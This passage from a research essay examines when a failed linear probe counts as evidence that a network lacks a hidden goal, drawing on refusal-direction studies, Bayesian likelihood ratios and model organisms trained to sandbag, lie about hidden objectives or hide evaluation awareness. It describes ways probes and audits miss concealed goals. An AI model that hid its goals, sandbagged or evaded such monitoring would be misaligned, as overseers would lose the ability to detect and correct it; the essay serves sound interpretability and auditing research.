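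This agent's estimate of future reward has to be linear in the network's last activations, because the network calculates it as a weighted sum of them. A suitable linear probe there could therefore read the estimate exactly. Although the estimate is related to the agent's goal, it tracks how well things are going and doesn't reveal what the agent is trying to do.

### One direction for refusal, or several

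Training gives chatbots a lasting tendency to refuse harmful requests, which is more like a goal than most of the variables that researchers probe. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that controlled refusal. Removing it made the model refuse far fewer harmful requests, while adding more of it made the model refuse even harmless ones, such as a request for the physical benefits of yoga.

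Arditi and colleagues had looked for differences between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead used gradient descent to search for any direction that controlled refusal while leaving harmless requests alone. They found whole *cones* of such directions. A cone contains every combination

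λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. If b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone contains (1, 1) and (3, 1) but not (1, −1), whose second part might work against refusal. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although some directions in the larger cones had little effect. Bigger models seemed to support bigger cones.

Several directions might still act on the same mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction could weaken another in later layers, even when the two were at right angles, because the nonlinear steps in between mix them. They then searched for directions that didn't affect each other at any layer and found several that each influenced refusal. Such a flexible search might find directions that can control refusal but normally play no part in it. As evidence against this, the researchers showed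 that changing the prompt was enough to weaken one of the directions. They also acknowledge that other regions of the activation space might control refusal.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) points out that most earlier studies average the differences between activations. Averaging is equivalent to sorting the differences into a single group, so it returns one direction no matter how many the network uses.

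*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports separate directions for 11 sets of requests that models refuse or should refuse. Some requests were harmful, while others were incomplete, were beyond the model's abilities or treated the model as a person. The cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4–0.6 (an angle of 53–66°), and some pairs were almost at right angles. The directions came from as few as 32 prompts of each kind, so noise may explain part of the difference. But noise wouldn't explain why the directions for safety-related refusals resembled each other more than they resembled the rest.

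Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often a model refused, but the choice of direction changed the style of refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details. But when Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests while still refusing roughly 30–50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Someone who tested only harmful requests could easily have concluded that this one direction accounted for all refusals.

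*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that refusals of harmless requests spread over more dimensions than refusals of harmful ones. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for recognising that a request is harmful from a direction for refusing it. A model could still recognise harm after it had stopped refusing. This matters when inferring goals, because recognising harm is more like a belief, while refusing is more like a disposition to act.

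The first linear result therefore missed a good deal of structure. Most of the structure found since is also linear, consisting of extra directions and subspaces, so refusal is still evidence that linear methods will find *something*, but weaker evidence that a particular probe will. If a probe's weights lie along the direction for one kind of refusal, another kind whose direction has a cosine of 0.5 with it moves the probe's score only half as far, and a kind at right angles doesn't move the score at all. A probe for a goal could fail in the same way if its training examples covered only one of the ways the goal shows up.

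### Rare facts

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, investigated when linear structure appears. They studied factual relations such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they looked for a single linear map

o ≈ Ws + b

from the activation s for the subject ("France") in a middle layer to the final activation o, from which the model predicts the answer ("Paris"). They estimated W and b from eight examples. To score the map, they used it to edit the subject's activation and measured how often the model's answer changed as intended, for instance from the trumpet to the guitar for Miles Davis.

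They then counted how often each subject and answer had appeared together in the training text. This count correlated strongly with the score (r = 0.82), more strongly than the frequency of the subject or the answer alone. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, relations consistently scored above 0.9 if their terms appeared together at least 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, which is similar in size, and about 4,000 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. It didn't matter whether these appearances came early or late in training.

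The model hasn't learned some of the relations below the threshold, but it evidently has learned which constellation a star belongs to. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples, while the linear map scored only 44%. These stars and constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average. Merullo and colleagues don't know how the model retrieves the information.

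This is weaker evidence of nonlinear encoding than it may seem, because the researchers tested only one map for the whole relation, estimated from eight examples. A linear probe trained on many stars, with a separate output for each constellation, might still succeed. Merullo and colleagues also leave open whether common concepts are more often encoded linearly or are just easier to find with current methods. The correlation doesn't show that frequency causes linearity.

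A goal might resemble the stars if the network acted on it only in unusual circumstances during training, and so had few occasions to learn a simple code for it. That would be a problem for safety researchers, since a hidden goal is likely to be of this kind. But the analogy is loose. A model has to learn each star's constellation separately, whereas one goal can guide behaviour in thousands of situations. A goal can also influence an agent's actions throughout training without anyone naming it. Merullo and colleagues studied only factual relations and left others for later work, so the idea remains untested for goals.

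### What linear searches leave out

The record of linear successes is also weaker evidence for linearity than it looks, because researchers have mostly searched with linear tools. Suppose that networks encode 100 interesting variables, 60 of them linearly, and that linear probes find 90% of those 60 and none of the rest. If researchers publish their successes and take each failure to mean that the variable is absent, the literature will contain 54 features, all linear. If all 100 variables were linear, it would contain 90 features, again all linear. Readers therefore can't tell which case is real from the fact that every reported feature is linear.

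The Sokoban study focused on concepts that networks represent linearly. When a linear probe failed, the researchers rejected the corresponding hypothesis about planning without trying a nonlinear probe.

A fairer estimate would start from variables that a network is known to have for some reason other than a successful probe. Merullo and colleagues nearly do this, because a model's answers show whether it has learned a relation. The models' accuracy was far above the linear map's score on only two of the 24 relations they compared. The remaining fraction, 22/24 or about 0.92, would be an unreliable estimate of l, the probability that a network encodes a goal linearly if it encodes it at all, because the models were inaccurate on some of the relations and all 24 were facts about things like countries and companies. A comparable sample for goals would need many networks that researchers knew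 to have particular goals, and a count of how many of those goals a linear probe could find.

Without such a sample, any value of l for a goal is partly a guess. A value of about 0.7 seems reasonable for a variable that the network uses widely and that came up often in training. If the other two probabilities are 0.9, a failed probe would then lower the probability of the goal from 50% to about 30%. There is little basis for choosing a value that high for a goal that was rarely relevant in training.

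## When linearity must be tested before a null result counts

Researchers can only guess how likely a network is to encode a goal linearly. That guess can be enough to justify trying linear probes first, since they can try something else if the probes fail. But to conclude from the failure that the network lacks the goal, they need a better reason to think that a linear probe would have found it if it were there.

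Researchers could treat linearity as a *working assumption*, which guides their search until they learn that it doesn't hold in the case at hand, or as a *tested premise*, which they don't use in an argument until they have evidence for it. There are good reasons to make it a working assumption. Linear probes need little compute and have found many variables, and no science tests all its premises before drawing conclusions. But a linear probe that misses a goal gets the same score as one that had nothing to find, so a null result gives researchers no reason to give up the assumption.

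### Two ways to defeat a presumption

The philosopher John Pollock's *Justification and Defeat* (1994) describes two ways in which further information can defeat a presumption, such as that a thing is red because it looks red. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to deny the conclusion, such as a reliable friend telling you that the thing is white. An *undercutting defeater* is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. If red lights are shining on the thing, it might look red whatever its colour, so its appearance no longer supports the belief that it is red, but the lights are no reason to think that it isn't.

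Under the working assumption, a failed linear probe creates a presumption that the network doesn't encode the variable. The small recurrent networks that stored lists as onions could repeat the lists, which was a rebutting defeater. In the grid world, the linear probe would have failed on scattered walls however the model encoded them, which was an undercutting defeater. Learning this put the researcher back where she would have been without the probe, but gave her no evidence that the model did encode the map.

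Researchers could find these defeaters because they knew what the networks had to do and how the probes worked. They may not be able to do the same for a hidden goal. If the goal hasn't yet affected the network's behaviour, they can't use that behaviour to rebut the null result, and if the network uses a code nobody has thought of, nobody will know that the null result is uninformative. The working assumption is therefore less safe for a well-hidden goal than in cases where defeaters are easy to find.

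Pollock also separates deciding what to believe from deciding what to do. If two picnic sites look equally good, it is sensible to pick one at random. But a doctor with equally good evidence for two mild diseases shouldn't pick one at random to treat if treating the wrong one would make the patient much worse. Choosing which layer to probe next is like choosing a picnic site, because a mistake does little harm. Declaring a model free of a dangerous goal is more like treating the patient, so researchers should test the linearity assumption first.

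### Support that doesn't assume the answer

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, argued in "Testability" (1999) that auxiliary assumptions need independent support. If a researcher needs an assumption to test one hypothesis against another, her reasons for accepting it shouldn't depend on the test's outcome or presuppose that either hypothesis is true.

It is circular to interpret a linear probe's null result by assuming whether the network has a harmful goal, since the probe was supposed to help settle that question. A researcher who is sure that the network is harmless might say that her probe must be working because it found no harmful goal, while one who is sure that the network has a harmful goal might say that the encoding must be nonlinear because the probe missed it.

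Evidence from other variables can avoid this circularity, but it must also be relevant. Lee and colleagues warn that citing results about unrelated features and different layers can create an "illusion" of theoretical justification.

Researchers may not need to establish linearity itself. Dethier (2019), in *How to do Things With Theory*, argues that scientists use auxiliary hypotheses as tools, which have to be reliable, rather than as premises, which have to be true, as Duhem's argument assumes. For probes, this suggests measuring how often a linear probe finds goals of a certain kind in networks that have them. If it nearly always does, its failure on a new network of the same sort is good evidence that the network has no such goal, even if nobody knows exactly how these networks encode their goals.

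### Why a successful probe needs less support

If a linear probe succeeds on new inputs and beats suitable controls, the variable is linearly readable, so researchers need to assume linearity only when interpreting a failed probe. Success doesn't show that the network uses the variable, let alone that it has a goal, and the probe may have read a different variable from the intended one. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) examines probes for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), sycophancy and bias. The text that a model reads or writes can give such behaviour away, for example when the prompt asks for it or the model mentions it while reasoning. When the researchers removed this text, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance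 and 1 is perfect.

The researchers also trained models to show these behaviours without mentioning them. For bias, the probes scored 0.58 on these models, compared with 0.74 in tests that included the telltale text. For sandbagging, they scored 0.51 compared with 0.89. The sandbagging probe may have learned a direction that tracks the telltale text and so missed a linear encoding of sandbagging itself. The score of 0.51 therefore doesn't show that the models encoded sandbagging nonlinearly or didn't encode it at all. The same flaw in the training data can also produce a misleadingly high score when the telltale text is present.

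### What a null result is worth

Let L be the probability that a network with the goal encodes it linearly at the place examined. (This combines r and l from the earlier calculation.) Let s be the probability that the probe succeeds if there is such an encoding, and f the probability that it succeeds if there isn't. If the network lacks the goal, the probe fails with probability 1 − f. If the network has the goal, the probe fails with probability 1 − Ls − (1 − L)f. Dividing the first by the second gives the null result's *likelihood ratio* against the goal:

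(1 − f) / (1 − Ls − (1 − L)f).

A ratio of 5 means that the probe is five times as likely to fail if the goal is absent as if it is present. A ratio of 1 means that the failure is no evidence either way. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the results are:

| L | Null result: ratio against the goal | Probability of the goal after a null result, starting from 50% | Success: ratio in favour of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
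| 0.9 | 5.1 | 16% | 16.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 36% | 9.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 48% | 2.7 |

Doubts about linearity weaken a null result more than they weaken a success. When L is 0.5, a success favours the goal by 9.5 to 1, while a failure counts against it by only 1.8 to 1. This advantage depends on a low false-positive rate, f. If telltale text or some other shortcut raises f to 0.3, a success favours the goal by only 2 to 1.

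In 2009, Sober used likelihoods to assess the slogan that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence. A fossil intermediate between two species favours the hypothesis that they share an ancestor, so failing to find one must count against that hypothesis. But it may count very little, because few organisms leave fossils that anyone finds. Similarly, if a probe is more likely to succeed when a goal is present than when it is absent, its failure is some evidence that the goal is absent, but that evidence can be too weak to matter.

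Training more linear probes doesn't make up for a low L, the probability that the network would encode the goal linearly if it had it. Suppose L is 0.5 and two linear probes fail, with errors that are independent given the encoding. The combined likelihood ratio against the goal is 1.98, rather than the 3.3 you would get by squaring the single-probe ratio of about 1.8, because both probes would miss a nonlinear encoding. However many linear probes fail, the ratio can't exceed 1/(1 − L), which is 2 here. To get stronger evidence, the researcher has to learn more about how the network would encode the goal, or use a different kind of test.

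### Planting a goal to see whether a probe finds it

The most direct way to learn how often a probe finds goals is to train some networks to have a known goal and try the probe on them. Researchers call a model trained to have a known behaviour a *model organism*. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Marks and colleagues (2025) trained one with the hidden objective of pleasing the reward models that score answers during training. Teams who didn't know the objective identified it using several methods, including sparse autoencoders.

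*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on eight versions of the language model Qwen3.6-27B. Each had learned to pursue a hidden goal, such as fabricating citations on AI-safety questions, and to deny having it. The researchers asked each model about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. The model denied having any of them, so the probe had to distinguish lies about its own goal from honest denials of the others. This avoids the problem that a network's goal may never vary, because some of its denials are false and others are true.

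The probes were trained on about 153,000 other examples, mostly conversations in which the text itself showed whether a statement was false. They achieved AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.997 on five of the eight models. Linear and nonlinear probes did almost equally well, with median AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.91, which is a good reason to expect the same kind of lie to be linearly readable in similar models. But the probes may not add much, because comparing how likely each model was to admit or deny lying worked about as well as the most powerful probe.

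Seven of the eight models came from *Did you lie?* (2026), which, according to Hollinsworth and colleagues, had found probes ineffective at detecting lies about hidden goals. The later probes succeeded on most of the same models, so the earlier ones must have missed information that was there. In those cases, the detection premise was false, and giving up linearity would have been a mistake.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth model to recommend renting computer chips from a fictional company, but only to enterprise customers. The probe caught 94% of the model's lies about this goal when the prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer, but only 2% of the same denials when the prompt identified the user as a free customer. The false-positive rate was 2% in both settings. A null result would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 16 in the first setting and 1 in the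 second. The researchers suggest that with free customers the model takes on a different persona, which "believes" it has no hidden goal. A positive control on one set of prompts may therefore do little to validate a null result on another.

A control can also show that probes shouldn't be trusted yet. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised that it was being tested, without mentioning this in its reasoning. This recognition is a hidden internal state, though not a goal, and the symbol shows when it is present. On one set of harmful requests, the model used the symbol 5% of the time, or 94% when told in the prompt that the conversation was an evaluation. The researchers then tried ten linear probes and two other families of methods on the activations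 that came before the symbol, but none could reliably predict whether it would appear.

The experiment shows that s can be low when researchers transfer probes from one model to another, as someone looking for an unknown goal may have to do. It doesn't show that the model's awareness of tests was nonlinear. The researchers built the probes on the original model, before the extra training, so that the probes couldn't learn what the symbol meant. The relevant directions may have changed during that training, and the model may not have recognised the test yet at some of the positions the researchers examined.

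### Why planted goals may mislead

A positive control works only if the model has the planted goal. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 models from AuditBench, a public collection of models with hidden behaviours. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed. If a probe had failed to find the behaviour in the other six, that might have been because the behaviour was weak or absent.

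Even a model that behaves as intended may not have the intended internal state. *Did you lie?* surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them had internalised the beliefs meant to drive their behaviour. A model can learn to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of prompt without representing any goal, just as a chess program can bring its queen out early without an explicit goal of doing so.

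How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily others can find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. Some models learned from documents describing the behaviour and others from conversations demonstrating it. An AI investigator tried to identify each behaviour. In one group of models trained on documents, tools that examine or change activations raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. In models trained on conversations, the tools made almost no difference.

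Szablewski and colleagues studied this more systematically by planting three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in small language models. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirks were still much easier to find in some models than in others. The most realistic method mixed examples of the quirk into a stage of the model's original training instead of adding them afterwards, and the resulting quirks were often among the hardest to find. Quirks that a model had learned by imitating another model were usually even harder to find.

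These results suggest that ordinary positive controls make probes look better than they are, but such controls can also have the opposite effect. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that planting a behaviour can damage a model's other abilities. They re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models using the *logit lens*, a mostly linear readout that applies the model's final word-scoring step to activations from earlier layers. It revealed the planted behaviour more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A probe might therefore fail on a damaged model but succeed on an undamaged one with the same goal.

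Most of the tools in these comparisons weren't supervised probes, so the figures aren't direct estimates of s. They do suggest planting the same goal in several ways, checking that each model shows the behaviour only when it should and otherwise works normally, and reporting the range of results. If a probe finds the goal in 90% of networks trained one way and 40% of those trained another, with f at 0.05, its null result has a likelihood ratio between 1.6 and 9.5. That range is more informative than an average because nobody knows which method most resembles how a model would acquire a goal by accident.

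### Tests on the network itself

Researchers can also test linear probes on other variables in the same network, such as which side a mouse's cheese is on. If a probe for that side fails at a layer that must carry the information, a failed goal probe at the same layer is little evidence that the goal is absent. If the probe for the side succeeds, the layer encodes at least one relevant variable linearly and the probe's training procedure works there. The more the known variable resembles the goal, the better this control is, as with the two kinds of plan researchers looked for in the Sokoban agent.

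Trying other layers and other versions of the variable makes the search more likely to include a linear encoding, if there is one, but it also creates more opportunities for false positives. Suppose a researcher thinks that a single variable has a 50% chance of being the right one, and that a list of 20 has an 80% chance of including it. If each probe has a 5% chance of succeeding by accident, independently of the others, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will succeed when the goal is absent. A success anywhere on the list would then favour the goal by only 1.4 to 1. If all 20 probes failed, the result would count against the goal by about 3.5 to 1, compared with 1.8 to 1 if the single probe failed. A broad search therefore strengthens a null result, but the researcher should retest any success on fresh data and check for shortcuts that could produce the same false positive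 again.

Comparing the linear probe with a nonlinear one can be another check, as long as both get the same data and labels and the linear probe is tested fairly, which it wasn't in the grid world. If the two probes do equally well on known variables of the same kind as the goal, that supports linearity.

Interventions can show whether a behaviour depends on linear features. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on two language models with planted objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse. When the researchers suppressed features they had found with a sparse autoencoder, the models stopped showing the objectives altogether. Suppressing the features only while the models read the prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength. A badly timed intervention could therefore have produced a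 null result.

This is good evidence that the models needed those features to express their objectives, but not that the features encoded the objectives. The researchers found the features using complete transcripts, in which the models were already praising the dessert. Suppressing a feature for "text that praises this dessert" could stop the praise without removing whatever led the model to praise the dessert in the first place.

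### When to stop testing

One objection to the tested-premise policy is that the testing never ends. A positive control has its own premises, for example that the planted goal is present and resembles the goal in question. If researchers must test those premises too, and then the premises of those tests, they can never use a null result.

The policy requires evidence about linearity because linearity is doubtful and makes a large difference to the conclusion. It doesn't require evidence for every premise, since many others are much safer or easier to check. For instance, anyone can see whether a model organism shows its planted behaviour. Under Pollock's account of presumptions, a researcher can also rely on a premise of her control experiment until she has a specific reason to doubt it.

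She can also decide in advance how strong the evidence has to be. Suppose she wants a null result to have a likelihood ratio of at least 5, and f is 0.05. The probe can then miss the goal in at most 19% of the networks that have it. If she plants the goal in 15 networks and the probe finds it in all of them, she can be 95% confident that the probe meets this standard for networks of that kind. She doesn't have to test linearity and detection separately, because a miss counts against the probe whatever its cause. This test doesn't cover the risk that planted goals differ from natural ones, so it matters how she plants them.

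Testing for linearity isn't worthwhile if a researcher would keep monitoring a model closely whether the ratio was 1 or 5. She can report the null result without the test, but only as a fact about linear readability.

### Can the goal hypothesis still lose?

A different objection is that dropping the linearity assumption after every failure makes the goal hypothesis unfalsifiable. If a linear probe fails, defenders of the hypothesis can say that the encoding is nonlinear. If an MLP fails too, they can say that the encoding is more complicated, or in another layer, and so on.

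The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists may protect a theory in this way, within limits. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, he divided a research programme into a *hard core* of central claims and a *protective belt* of auxiliary hypotheses, which scientists revise when a prediction fails. For example, if the Earth moves around the Sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift against the more distant ones over the year. For nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory, nobody could detect this shift. Astronomers kept the theory anyway, and in 1838 better instruments showed that the shift existed but was tiny.

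Lakatos called a programme *progressive* if its revisions lead to new predictions, at least some of which turn out to be true, and *degenerating* if they only explain away failures after the event. The switch from colours to "mine" and "yours" in the Othello network was progressive because it led to simple edits that changed the network's moves as predicted, whereas saying that a goal must be "encoded nonlinearly somehow" predicts nothing new.

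Hollinsworth and colleagues' least successful case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a probe has failed or the model doesn't believe it has the goal. Their probe achieved an AUROC of only 0.63 on a model that they had expected to lie about deliberately doing badly at mathematics. They argue that the probe was working and that the model didn't necessarily believe it had this goal. They showed that the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. This new result is what we would expect if they were right. But we would also expect it if the model had believed it had the goal all along and the probe had missed it, because the example put evidence of the behaviour into the text, and the probe had learned mainly from lies that contradicted the text.

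Probability theory also limits how far a researcher can explain away failed probes by proposing stranger encodings. Suppose she starts at even odds that a network has a goal. If it does, she thinks there is a 50% chance that a linear probe could read it, a 30% chance that only an MLP could, and a 20% chance that neither could. Each probe has a 90% chance of finding what it can read, and neither gives false positives. If the linear probe fails, she can say that any goal is probably nonlinear, but the probability that there is a goal also falls, from 50% to about 35%. If the MLP fails too, and the probes' errors are independent, it falls to 19%. Because she set her probabilities in advance, she can't say after each failure that she had always expected a stranger encoding.

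In this example, no number of failed probes of these two kinds could lower the probability below about 17%, because neither kind could read certain encodings. Behaviour can still provide evidence about the goal hypothesis. Someone who claims that a network has an unreadable goal should be able to describe circumstances in which the goal would affect the network's behaviour, and other researchers can then test the network in those circumstances.
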